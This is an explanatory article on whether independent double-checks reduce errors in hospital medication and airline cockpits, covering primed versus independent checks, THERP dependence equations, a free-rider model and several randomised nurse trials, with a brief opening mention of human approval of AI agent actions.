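# Do independent double-checks reduce errors? Evidence from medicine and aviation, and what it predicts for human approval of AI actions

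## What a double-check is in a hospital and in a cockpit

A double-check is a safety procedure in which a second person verifies work before anyone relies on it. In hospitals, one nurse prepares a dose of a dangerous drug and another confirms it before the patient receives it. On every airline flight, two pilots share the cockpit and each must check the other. Hospitals and airlines do this because a second person may notice a mistake that the first one missed. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, use a similar arrangement in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it.

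The term "double-check" covers quite different practices. One nurse may redo a colleague's whole calculation from the doctor's order, while another may glance at a syringe and sign. Hospitals record both as double-checks, so it helps to follow one check in each field from start to finish.

### A morphine infusion for a child

Suppose a doctor orders a continuous morphine infusion of 20 micrograms per kilogram per hour for a boy who weighs 15 kilograms. (The figures only illustrate the arithmetic.) Children's doses depend on body weight, so the nurse has no standard dose to recognise and must calculate one. The boy needs 15 × 20 = 300 micrograms an hour. The nurse draws up 10 milligrams of morphine and adds saline until the syringe holds 50 millilitres, which puts 200 micrograms in each millilitre. The pump must run at 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5 millilitres an hour. She labels the syringe, loads it into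 the pump, enters the rate and connects the line.

She can make a mistake at almost every step. If she reads the boy's weight in pounds (33) as kilograms, he gets more than twice the intended dose. If she drops the decimal point and enters 15 for 1.5, he gets ten times the intended dose. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, cites such tenfold errors in arguing for careful checks on children's drugs. She may also pick up the wrong ampoule, or connect the syringe to the wrong line if the boy has several.

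So before she starts the pump, a second nurse checks her work. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, lists what to verify. The checker compares the preparation with the order: the patient, the drug, the dose or rate, the route into the body and the timing. The checker also looks at things the order alone cannot settle, such as whether the dose makes sense for this child's weight and age, whether the formula is right for the units, and whether the arithmetic is correct. Finally, the checker confirms that the nurse used the right diluent in the right volume, that the pump settings match, and that the line runs to the correct port and channel.

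### The same check done two ways

In an **independent double-check**, the second person works out or verifies the answer without knowing the first person's answer. The second nurse takes the order and the boy's weight, does the sum herself and writes down 1.5 before she looks at the pump. If the pump reads 15, the nurses have to find out why the numbers differ before the boy gets any morphine. WA Health's *Independent double checks*, a poster from the health department of Western Australia, describes two people who check "alone and apart from each other" and then compare results. The department also suggests that the first nurse ask her colleague to check that she has the correct medication and dose for the patient, without naming the medication or the dose.

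In a **primed double-check**, the first person shares information that may influence the checker. Here the first nurse holds up the syringe, says it is the boy's morphine, 10 milligrams in 50 millilitres, running at 15 an hour, and asks her colleague to check it. The second nurse looks at the pump, sees 15 and agrees. She has confirmed that the pump matches what her colleague said, but she has not compared either with the order. ISMP warns against saying "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" because of the risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

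The first nurse can prime the checker without speaking, because her answer is already on the pump's display and on the label she wrote. A checker who starts by reading either one sees that answer before doing any work of her own. She also cannot repeat some steps. Morphine and saline make a clear liquid, so she has to take the syringe's contents on trust unless she watched her colleague draw up the drug or can inspect what remains in the ampoule.

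Two people who check separately can still rely on the same wrong information. If someone has recorded the boy's weight wrongly in his chart, two nurses who never speak to each other will calculate the same wrong rate. **Dependence** is the degree to which a checker is more likely to miss an error because the first person made or missed it, and it limits how much a second checker can add.

Researchers often use a looser definition than ISMP's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, count any procedure in which two nurses verify key patient and drug details before administration as a double-check. They note that nurses' actual practice ranges from independent verification to primed confirmation. Most studies compare double-checking with a **single check**, in which one person verifies the task alone.

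### Which drugs need a second nurse

Morphine is a **high-alert medication**, a drug that is likely to cause serious harm if a nurse gives it wrongly. Other examples are insulin, chemotherapy and heparin, which slows blood clotting. A nurse may be no more likely to make a mistake with insulin than with an antibiotic, but a mistake with insulin is more likely to kill the patient.

Hospitals and health authorities set the rules that nurses must follow, and they disagree on how much double-checking to require. Alberta Health Services, a public provider in Canada, requires all its health care professionals to get an independent double-check for high-alert medications. ISMP, a prominent advocate of the practice, recommends it only for selected high-alert drugs, patients and tasks, because staff who must check everything lack the time to check anything properly. It also wants hospitals to decide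 what each check is supposed to catch. ISMP considers bedside barcode scanning more reliable than a colleague for verifying the drug, the dose and the patient, but thinks a second person may be the best defence against a badly programmed pump or a mix-up of lines. For the boy's morphine, a scanner would check the ampoule and the wristband, and a second nurse would check the pump and the tubing.

### Setting a cleared altitude

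In an airliner, the second checker is the other pilot, who is already in the next seat. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the two roles. The **pilot flying** controls the aircraft's path. The **pilot monitoring** watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The two pilots can swap roles during a flight, and the captain may hold either.

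Older documents use the term "pilot not flying" for the pilot monitoring. US Airways dropped that term because it described what the pilot was not doing, and the airline wanted a name for what he should be doing (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002, *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*).

Suppose the aircraft is descending on autopilot and an air traffic controller clears it to 11,000 feet, meaning that the crew may descend to that altitude and must stop there. The autopilot will level off at whatever number stands in a small window on its control panel, so a wrong number sends the aircraft to a wrong altitude. Pilots easily confuse 10,000 with 11,000 over the radio, where the controller may speak the digits one by one. EUROCONTROL's *Pilot-Controller Communications*, a 2004 briefing note from the European air traffic management organisation, describes a procedure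 typical of many airlines. With the controller's part included, it runs as follows:

1. A pilot reads the clearance back over the radio, and the controller listens for mistakes.
2. The pilot flying sets 11,000 in the window. (With the autopilot off, the pilot monitoring does this, so that the pilot flying can keep flying.)
3. The pilot flying calls out the altitude now set.
4. The pilot monitoring looks at the window and announces the value there.

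The crew checks again as the aircraft nears its target altitude. *ALAR Briefing Note 3-2*, from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, recommends that they say "one thousand to go" when 1,000 feet remain. According to Sumwalt and colleagues, US Airways had both pilots concentrate on leveling off over those last 1,000 feet. The pilot monitoring keeps watching and so has another chance to notice an error after it has begun to take effect, whereas a second nurse usually checks once and returns to her own patients.

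A **callout** is a short standard phrase, such as "one thousand to go", that a pilot says aloud at a fixed point or when something departs from the plan. A **checklist** is a written list of items that the crew confirms at a set stage of the flight, usually with one pilot reading and the other answering. The FAA advises answering with the actual setting rather than "set" or "checked", which give the other pilot less to compare. Nurses use checklists too, and ISMP similarly advises naming the exact details to compare on the label and the order.

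The altitude check is independent if the pilot monitoring was listening when the controller spoke, because he can compare what he heard with the altitude window. If he was making an announcement to the passengers instead, the check is primed. He knows only the number his colleague just called out, so when he reads 10,000 aloud from the window, he can't tell whether the controller said 11,000. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests a variant in which each pilot first says what he heard and then points to the window. This shows whether the pilots disagree about the clearance itself, though the one who speaks second has still heard the first one's answer.

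The FAA's guidance is not binding, but *Pilot monitoring* (2022), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a pilot who sits at the controls of a US airliner without flying it to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's own manual. The FAA wants both pilots to verify items including the altitude settings before take-off and the flaps and landing gear before landing. It asks for a stricter check when pilots program the navigation computers before departure, with one pilot entering the data and the other confirming them independently. In Britain, the civil aviation regulator, the CAA, expects both pilots to cross-reference and acknowledge every altitude clearance.

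### Two ways a checker can let up

**Social loafing** is putting less effort into a task shared with others than into the same task done alone. The first nurse may calculate less carefully because a colleague will check her work, and the colleague may check less carefully because she trusts the first nurse's calculation.

**Automation bias** is relying on an automated system's output instead of checking other available information. Examples are a nurse who accepts the rate from a pump's built-in calculator without looking at the order, and a pilot who assumes the autopilot has levelled off without looking at the altimeter.

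### Errors caught, errors that get through, and harm

Studies of double-checking measure different outcomes, and a check can do well on one of them and show nothing on another.

Some studies count the errors that a checker catches. Aviation researchers call an error **trapped** when the crew catches and corrects it. The **catch rate** is the share of existing errors that the checker detects. Calculating it requires knowing about the missed errors too, so a ward's log of mistakes that its nurses caught is not enough. To get this information, researchers can plant errors in a simulation or send observers to watch real work.

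Other studies count the errors that nobody catches. In a hospital these are **medication administration errors**, in which what the nurse gave differs from the doctor's order in drug, dose, route, time or patient. The aviation counterpart is an error that alters the aircraft's path, such as an altitude deviation, which the Flight Safety Foundation defines as a departure of 300 feet or more from the assigned altitude. European sources call this a level bust. *Level Bust*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, includes a type in which the crew accepts the clearance correctly but sets the wrong altitude and neither pilot notices, which is a failure of the check described above.

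Harm is another separate outcome, such as an injured patient, a collision, or passengers hurt when the crew swerves to avoid one. Most errors that get through do not cause harm. A patient often tolerates a late or slightly wrong dose, and an aircraft at the wrong altitude usually meets no other aircraft before a controller notices.

This makes harm hard to measure. In an imaginary hospital, nurses prepare 10,000 infusions a year and make an error in 100 of them. On average, one in every 100 errors that reach a patient causes a serious injury. Without a second checker, all 100 errors reach patients, and the hospital can expect one serious injury a year. If second checkers catch 60 of the errors, only 40 reach patients, a drop that a careful observer would see within the year. Expected injuries also fall by 60 percent, to 0.4 a year, but chance can hide a difference between such small numbers.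 If injuries occur at random, the odds are about even that a year with the check will have at least as many injuries as a year without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need records from roughly 30 years with the check and 30 without.

This calculation depends on which drugs are checked. In 2019, reviewers of the research on double-checking argued that even a large cut in errors might prevent little harm, because so few errors injure anyone. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should reserve the check for the drugs most likely to cause catastrophic harm. If one error in ten caused a serious injury in the imaginary hospital, the same checkers would cut expected injuries from ten a year to four, and about three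 years of records on each side of the comparison would be enough to detect the drop.

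## Why a second checker should help, and how dependence shrinks the gain

A second checker should help because an error gets through only if both people miss it. Suppose two people check for the same errors and each misses 5 percent of them. If their misses are independent, the second person misses 5 percent of the errors the first person missed, so together they miss 0.25 percent of all errors. Out of 10,000 errors, one person working alone would miss 500, and the pair would miss 25.

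Adding checkers can help a lot even when each one is mediocre. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of suspect components. If inspectors worked independently, a second one of equal skill would raise the share found to 91 percent, and a third would raise it to 97.3 percent.

The same calculation applies when one person does the task and the other checks it. If a nurse gets 5 percent of doses wrong and her colleague misses 5 percent of those errors, 0.25 percent of all doses are wrong without anyone noticing.

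Multiplying is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the second person is equally likely to fail whether or not the first one did. The two people need separate information, so that they don't both rely on the same wrong number. They also have to reason separately, because two nurses who learned the same wrong formula will get the same wrong rate from a correct chart. And each has to work as carefully as if nobody else were checking.

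### The THERP equations

Engineers who estimate accident risk at nuclear power plants have long had to handle cases where these conditions fail. The standard method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which grew out of work on the reliability of nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final edition followed in 1983.

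They consider a worker whose work is checked by a second, equally accurate worker. The chance that both fail is the square of one worker's error rate only if the two are independent, which they call "most unusual". They show how far off an assumption of independence can be with an example of two neighbouring valves, either of which is enough to keep a system running. An operator forgets to reopen a given valve 1 time in 100. If the two errors were independent, he would forget both valves 1 time in 10,000. But if forgetting one always means forgetting the other, he forgets both 1 time in 100.

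Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes, so THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the equations from the 1983 edition. N is the base rate, or how often the second person would fail if the first person had no influence on her. The table applies the equations to two people who each have a base rate of 5 percent.

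| Level of dependence | Chance that the second person fails after the first has failed | Value when N = 5% | Chance that both fail | Errors that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% | 49 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 93 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 263 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 500 |

The three middle equations are weighted averages of N and 1. At low dependence, the second person is certain to repeat the first person's failure in 1 case out of 20 and fails at her usual rate in the other 19. The share of cases in which she is certain to repeat the failure rises to 1 in 7 at moderate dependence and 1 in 2 at high dependence.

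Even low dependence doubles the number of errors that both people miss, and high dependence multiplies it by more than ten. A pair with high dependence still does better than one person, but it cuts errors roughly in half rather than by the factor of 20 expected from multiplying the two error rates. Better training would hardly help such a pair. If the checker's own base error rate fell from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, her chance of missing a colleague's error would only fall from 52.5 percent to about 50 percent.

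These equations are less exact than they look. Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle levels by judgement, to get "believable answers" for nuclear plants, and described them as interim values. They had tried placing the levels at roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way from independence to certain failure, but dropped that scheme because the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. They also tell analysts to use real data instead of the equations wherever possible. Their chapter deals mainly with one person's successive tasks, so applying it to a second checker adds more guesswork.

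Analysts have nonetheless used the equations unchanged for over four decades, according to Yang and Park, who have begun to test them. They estimated the dependence between pairs of actions by students operating a simplified reactor simulator. In their eight estimates, failing the first action moved the probability of failing the second 20 to 100 percent of the way to certainty, compared with 5, 14 and 50 percent for THERP's middle levels. But each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and the student failed both actions in only one or two of them. There was also no second student checking the work. The NRC published a newer model in 2021, based on how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, though Yang and Park report that the field still relies on THERP.

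The equations are useful for seeing how quickly the benefit of a second checker shrinks as dependence grows, but none of this gives a trustworthy number for two nurses or two pilots.

### Where dependence comes from

Two people can be independent for one kind of error and completely dependent for another. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a tax return. A customer gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of his expenses. Even good accountants cannot catch the mistake, because they have only the customer's figures. But if the customer also fills in his own return separately, his arithmetic errors are independent of the firm's, and comparing the two returns would expose them.

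**A shared wrong input** does the same in a hospital. Take the boy on morphine from the previous section, and suppose that 100 dosing errors on his ward consist of 80 slips by the first nurse and 20 wrong weights in the chart. A second nurse who calculates every dose separately and overlooks 5 percent of the slips will miss 4 slips and all 20 errors caused by wrong weights, or 24 percent of the total. Even if she caught every slip, she would still miss the other 20 percent, because catching those errors requires weighing the children again.

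A syringe label can also be a shared wrong input. If the first nurse picks up the wrong ampoule and then writes "morphine" on the syringe, neither nurse can see the mistake by looking at the contents. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a post from the human-factors consultancy Human Reliability, describes an extreme version observed during research on hospital wards. One nurse would hold up a clear bag of fluid at a distance, and a colleague would confirm that it was saline. Nurses called this the "goldfish check" because all the colleague could establish was that the bag had no goldfish in it.

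**A shared misconception** can lead two people to make the same error even if they have the right information and never speak to each other. Swain and Guttmann note that an ambiguous instruction on a tax form is likely to mislead the same reader twice, even if the reader waits a day between readings and forgets the arithmetic. They expect dependence between colleagues to rise with similarity in status, training and responsibility. Two nurses from the same course may have learned the same wrong way to dilute a drug, and two pilots who descend to 10,000 feet at the same point every day may both hear "10,000" when the controller says "11,000".

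Some errors are hard for everybody to catch, such as a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. Suppose 90 of every 100 errors are easy, and each checker misses 1 percent of those, while the other 10 are hard, and each checker misses 41 percent of those. Each checker then misses 5 percent of all errors, as in the opening example. But two checkers working in separate rooms will both miss 1.7 percent, nearly seven times the 0.25 percent we would get by multiplying 5 percent by 5 percent, because the errors that get past the first checker are mostly the hard ones. A hospital that tests its nurses one at a time and multiplies their miss rates will therefore overestimate how many errors a pair will catch.

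**Sight of the first answer**, as in a primed double-check, lets the checker judge whether a number seems acceptable without calculating anything. If the boy's pump should run at 1.5 millilitres an hour, a setting of 1,500 would stop her, but 1.8 probably would not. Cymek describes a similar risk in X-ray screening. When the first screener marks a suspicious spot, the second can verify it by looking only at the marked area and give less attention to the rest of the image, which is where anything the first screener missed would be. (Laboratory experiments have measured the loss of effort directly.)

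**Rank** can make a check fail even after the checker has found the error. A junior nurse who gets 1.5 when a senior colleague has entered 15 may assume that the mistake is her own and redo her sum until it agrees, or she may notice the error and say nothing. Calculating separately does not prevent this, because the problem arises when the two compare answers. Cymek cites interview research that names deference to authority as a risk of double-checking drug doses, and junior pilots can face the same problem with captains. Rank can also make a check stricter. Human Reliability reports from ward visits that a new nurse's work might get more attention than an experienced nurse's. That helps catch the new nurse's errors, but experienced nurses also make slips, and theirs get a lighter check.

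### When the first person relies on the check

So far we have assumed that the first person makes the same number of errors with or without a checker. If having a checker makes her less careful, an effect called social loafing, the checker has more errors to catch.

Let e be the share of tasks that the first person gets wrong when she works alone, and e′ the share that she gets wrong when she expects a check. Let m be the share of those errors that the checker misses. Without a check, a share e of tasks ends in an error that gets through. With one, the share is e′ × m. So the check reduces errors only if

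e′ × m < e.

In the imaginary hospital of the previous section, e is 1 percent (100 errors in 10,000 infusions) and m is 0.4, so 40 errors reach patients if the nurses stay as careful as before. If they relax and make 150 errors, the checkers miss 60, which is still better than 100 but loses a third of the benefit. If they make 250, the checkers miss 100, so the hospital is paying for a second nurse without protecting any more patients, and if they make more than 250, more errors reach patients than with no check at all.

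How much the first person can relax before a check stops helping depends on m, and so on dependence. With the 5 percent base rate in the table, an independent checker would still help until the first person's error rate had grown twentyfold, which is hard to imagine. At high dependence, a 1.9-fold increase would cancel the benefit.

It's not clear that first checkers relax. Cymek reviews a simulated inspection of copper parts in which people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people who worked alone. In quality-control experiments in a simulated chemical plant, people who went first did not reduce their effort either. Those results count against a large rise in e′, but a laboratory session cannot show how a nurse behaves after years of having a colleague check her work. Cymek also points out that people sometimes work harder in a group, for instance when others can see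 their individual contribution and they want to outdo one another. In that case e′ would be lower than e.

### The free-rider model

Economists would call this relaxation free-riding, which means leaving a shared job to others while still enjoying the result. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, built a small model of it, following the political scientist Scott Sagan's 2004 argument about adding security forces at nuclear sites.

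In the model, n people guard a system against errors. There is an error with probability e, and each person misses it with a probability m that depends on how hard he works. If everybody misses it, the system fails and each of them suffers a penalty B. Vigilance costs effort, written c(m), and this cost climbs more and more steeply as m falls towards zero. Each person chooses his own m to minimise his expected penalty plus the cost of his effort:

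e × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × B + c(mᵢ)

When everyone settles on the same m, that choice satisfies

e × mⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(m).

The left side is the penalties a person avoids by being slightly more vigilant. The right side is the extra effort this takes. Adding another person shrinks the left side, because that person might catch the error anyway. Everyone then becomes less vigilant until the two sides are equal again, so each person's miss rate rises with the size of the team.

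Cheng shows that a larger team is more reliable as a whole only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of vigilance is above 1, meaning that lowering m by 1 percent raises that marginal cost by more than 1 percent. When the marginal cost rises that steeply, people save a lot of effort by slackening a little, so they do not slacken far.

Suppose a person working alone would choose to miss 5 percent of errors, and each halving of his miss rate takes the same extra effort. The elasticity is then 1. If two such people work together, each will choose to miss 22.4 percent, so the pair misses 22.4 percent of 22.4 percent, or 5 percent, and the second person adds nothing. If each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before, the elasticity is 2. Each person in a pair then misses 13.6 percent, and together they miss 1.8 percent. That is better than one person alone, but about seven times the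 0.25 percent expected from the multiplication argument.

The people in this model do not share information or see one another's answers. Given how hard each one works, their misses are statistically independent, so multiplying their individual miss rates gives the correct miss rate for the pair. The pair falls short because each person's miss rate has risen. Separating two nurses so that neither knows the other's answer would not solve this problem, since each would still know that the other was checking.

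Cheng offers no data, and the model leaves out much of what makes people careful. Its guards have no professional pride, and they all receive the same penalty no matter who was careless. But if a hospital records what a nurse found before she compares answers with her colleague, it can see that she missed an error even when the colleague catches it. According to Cymek, earlier research found more social loafing when nobody could evaluate each person's contribution.

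## Randomised trials of nurse double-checking

In March 2026, researchers in Australia published a randomised trial of how much a second nurse adds when the check is truly independent. Westbrook (2026), who led the research, calls it the first trial to test this. Her article, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, is an opinion piece arguing that hospitals should stop making double-checks compulsory.

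The trial took place in a simulation, which let the researchers plant errors in sets of medicines without endangering anybody. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour sessions, with two nurses in each. A single nurse checked some of the sets, while for others both nurses separately checked the drug, the dose and the other details. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and the medicines used with each, so that neither practice nor an easy set would favour one method.

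The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to catch a planted error. The table shows the share they caught, with 95 percent confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data). The last column gives the double-check catch rate divided by the single-check rate, after statistical adjustment, so a ratio of 1 would mean no benefit.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Adjusted ratio |
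|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% (60.9–71.4) | 77.7% (72.9–81.9) | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) |
| Less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% (63.6–80.7) | 67.0% (57.3–75.4) | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) |
| 5 years or more | 63.2% (56.5–69.4) | 82.5% (77.0–86.8) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

Overall, the independent double-check caught more errors, but the interval for the ratio starts at 1.01, so the true benefit could be tiny. It took almost five minutes longer for each set of medicines (interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes).

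A single nurse missed 33.7 percent of the planted errors and a pair missed 22.3 percent, so adding the second nurse removed about a third of the misses. Two fully independent nurses who each missed 33.7 percent would together have missed only 11.4 percent. THERP's equation for high dependence gives 22.5 percent, which is very close to the observed rate. The close match is partly luck, because the interval for the pair runs from 18 to 27 percent. Reduced effort may partly explain why pairs missed more errors than fully independent nurses would have. Seeing each other's answers should not explain it, because the nurses were supposed to check separately.

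ISMP has used a much more optimistic figure, citing studies in which checkers caught up to 95 percent of errors. It calculates that a double-check could cut an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The 95 percent figures come from checks on pharmacy work, such as an experiment that planted artificial errors in medication carts and sample orders. If a second nurse removes only a third of the errors that a single nurse would miss, the same 10 percent rate falls to about 7 percent.

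### Experienced and early-career nurses

Experienced nurses accounted for all of the benefit. Alone they missed 36.8 percent of the errors, and with an independent double-check they missed 17.5 percent, less than half as many. That is not far from the 13.5 percent expected of two fully independent checkers. (The comparison assumes that both nurses were experienced, and some pairs may have been mixed.)

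Nurses with less than five years' experience gained nothing from the second check. They also did better than their experienced colleagues when checking alone, a difference Westbrook describes as significant. Perhaps recently trained nurses follow the steps of a check more literally, while experienced ones rely on their sense of what looks normal.

If a pair catches no more errors than one person, working in a pair must make at least one of them worse at checking. The researchers looked for social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone and as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors alone. They caught 73 percent alone, which implies that they caught about 58 percent as first checkers.

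These nurses seem to have failed the previous section's condition for a check to reduce errors, e′ × m < e. Alone, they missed 27 percent of the errors (e). As first checkers they missed about 42 percent (e′), and the second nurse missed nearly four-fifths of those (m), so the pair missed 33 percent of all the errors. This is a rough reconstruction because it mixes figures from different comparisons, and after adjustment the two methods were about equal for this group. But it shows how the benefit of a second check can be cancelled if the first checker misses more errors than they would alone.

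In the laboratory experiments that Cymek reviews, people who went first did not try less hard. The nurses in Westbrook's study may have behaved differently because they work with colleagues they usually rely on. Deference is another possible explanation, since a junior nurse who notices something odd but waits for her colleague to raise it could look the same in the data as one who isn't trying.

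In her summary of this finding, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This presumably compares how often an individual nurse caught errors in the two situations. It can't refer to the pair's combined catches, because two nurses together detected errors at a higher rate than one nurse checking alone.

If experience made no difference, a gap this wide between the two ratios would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100, treating the groups as separate samples. However, the researchers could randomise only the checking method, not how long someone had been a nurse, so the gap may be due to something else that varies with experience, such as the kind of ward a nurse works on. Subgroup results also often shrink when somebody repeats a trial.

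Westbrook concludes that nurses should use their own judgement about when a second check is warranted. The same numbers could support ISMP's policy of keeping the check for selected high-alert drugs, provided experienced nurses do it, since their 82.5 percent catch rate is the highest in the table. Her main objection is that independent double-checks are impractical. The nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do them on a busy ward, and the nurses she had earlier observed in a children's hospital almost never did.

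The trial also doesn't show whether independence itself helped, because it compared an independent double-check with a single check and had no group of nurses doing a primed double-check. Pairs of nurses who shared their answers might have caught fewer errors, or about as many in less time.

### Trials with real patients

Two earlier trials tested double-checking on hospital wards. Kruse and colleagues published the older one in 1992, and Alsulami (2013) describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children*. The trial ran for 46 weeks on three wards of a geriatric unit in Australia. The first ward had two nurses give medicines for 23 weeks and then switched to one, the second did the reverse, and the third used two nurses throughout. Because two wards tried both methods, a difference between the methods could not simply reflect one ward being more careful than another.

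The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse (interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55). The 29 percent reduction is close to the one-third reduction in misses in the 2026 trial. But Kruse and colleagues doubted that the reduction mattered clinically, because the absolute difference was small and 95 percent of the errors were relatively minor. At these rates, a second nurse has to check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. If 1 in 20 of the prevented errors would have been more than minor, preventing one of those takes about 23,000 checks.

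That result is not a reliable measure of the value of double-checks in general, for two reasons. The trial appears to have counted only errors that staff reported, so both rates omit wrong doses that nobody noticed. It also covered only "non-restricted" medicines, which would normally exclude drugs such as morphine, where a mistake is most likely to do serious harm.

The second ward trial tested double-checks only for insulin, a high-alert medication. Mary Beth Modic, a diabetes nurse specialist, led the trial on five wards of Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, which described it in *CNS Studies Insulin Double-Checking Procedure* (2016). One group of nurses gave insulin as usual, without a double-check, while the other asked a colleague for an independent check before each injection. The check included reviewing the doctor's order and the patient's blood glucose, verifying the type of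 insulin and the amount in the syringe, and confirming that the dose was correct and necessary.

Over four weeks, nurses had more than 5,200 occasions to give insulin to 266 patients. They made no error on 71.2 percent of the occasions with the double-check and 66.3 percent of those without it. After adjusting for differences between patients and between nurses, the researchers found that the check reduced only one type of error, wrongly leaving out a dose. It made no detectable difference to wrong doses or wrong types of insulin, which are the mistakes people usually want a second check to catch.

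Modic estimated that 97 percent of the errors involved timing, such as insulin given too late for a meal. A second nurse can do little about these errors, because inspecting the syringe cannot undo a delay and finding her may lengthen it. Each double-check took seven minutes on average, so a nurse with four patients who each needed four doses would spend nearly two hours of a 12-hour shift on checks.

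The lack of an effect on wrong doses is only weak evidence that double-checking doesn't prevent them, though. If only 3 percent of the errors were unrelated to timing, the whole trial had about 50 such errors, which the researchers then divided by type and by group. With so few errors, double-checking could have prevented a third of the wrong doses without producing a detectable difference.

### Two smaller simulations

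Researchers can make up for this shortage of errors by planting them. Alsulami did this with 21 nurses in a British children's hospital. The nurses prepared and gave medicines to dummy patients, sometimes alone and sometimes with a colleague. He built one to three problems into each scenario, including prescribing mistakes and drugs the patient should not have had.

Nurses working alone caught 49 of 76 problems (64 percent), and pairs caught 37 of 42 (88 percent). The pairs took about as long as the single nurses. While preparing or giving the medicines, participants also made four mistakes of their own during single checks and one during double-checks, which is too few to compare.

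In Alsulami's trial, nurses working alone caught 64 percent of errors, close to the 66 percent in the 2026 trial, but pairs caught 88 percent, compared with 78 percent in 2026. Two independent checkers would be expected to catch 87 percent, about what Alsulami's pairs achieved. But the pairs had only 42 chances to catch an error, so their result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 75 to 95 percent, and the two trials don't conflict. The 2026 estimate is more reliable because nurses in that trial had more than five times as many chances to catch an error.

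Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-checking or double-checking. The pairs treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a scenario with two planted errors. Single-checkers noticed a wrong vial 54 percent of the time, and double-checkers noticed it every time. An error in a weight-based dose was noticed by 9 percent of single-checkers and 33 percent of double-checkers.

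The wrong vial was the easier error to detect because a nurse could compare it with the order and see that they differed. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a drip bag. The weight-based error, as Pfeiffer points out, was in the prescription itself, so the syringe matched the order. To find the error, a nurse had to use the patient's weight and the correct dose per kilogram. A second nurse who repeated the first nurse's comparison would not find it either, however independently she worked.

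Two in three double-checking pairs still missed the dosing error, and the improvement in detection from 9 to 33 percent may be due to chance. The trial divided only 43 pairs between two groups, so about two pairs caught the error in one group and seven in the other. NursingCenter (2019), a website for nurses, notes in a literature review that the difference was not statistically significant. In their commentary on the trial, *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, Berdot and Sabatier therefore call for studies with more statistical power.

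The pairs of nurses caught the vial every time, which is better than multiplying the miss rates would predict. Two nurses who each had a 54 percent chance of noticing it independently would catch it 79 percent of the time. The difference could be chance in so small a trial, but two nurses who talk about an odd-looking vial may also settle a doubt that either would have let go alone.

Conversation can also make a check worse. ISMP describes cases, apparently from this trial, in which the first nurse suspected an error but a more experienced second nurse talked her out of acting on it. The first nurse would have caught those errors if she had been checking alone.

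### How specific instructions change what a checker finds

All these trials varied the number of nurses. White and colleagues (2010), whose experiment both Alsulami and ISMP cite, always used a second nurse and varied her checklist. Ten nurses from a chemotherapy unit in Toronto acted as second checkers in a mock-up of their clinic. An actor playing a colleague programmed portable infusion pumps, and each nurse checked 14 of them while looking after her own patients and handling interruptions. She used the unit's existing checklist for seven pumps and a revised one for the other seven.

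| Planted error | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 90% | 80% |
| Drug meant for another patient | 15% | 80% |
| Label does not match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order clinically wrong for this patient | 0% | 0% |

Only the change in the second row was statistically significant. The old form had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's wristband, and nurses routinely skipped it. The researchers made this an item in the new form's list and named the two details to compare (the patient's name and medical record number). The catch rate rose by 65 percentage points.

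Adding nurses could hardly have achieved the same improvement. If one nurse catches 15 percent of wrong-patient errors, two independent nurses catch 28 percent, and it takes ten to reach 80 percent. Even this estimate is too generous, because all ten would probably skip the wristband for the same reason. In Pfeiffer's terms, the nurses using the old form mostly weren't making the comparison at all, rather than making it badly, and adding checkers doesn't help if none of them looks for the error. The 65-point gain depends on the very low starting rate of 15 percent, and on only 20 planted errors per checklist.

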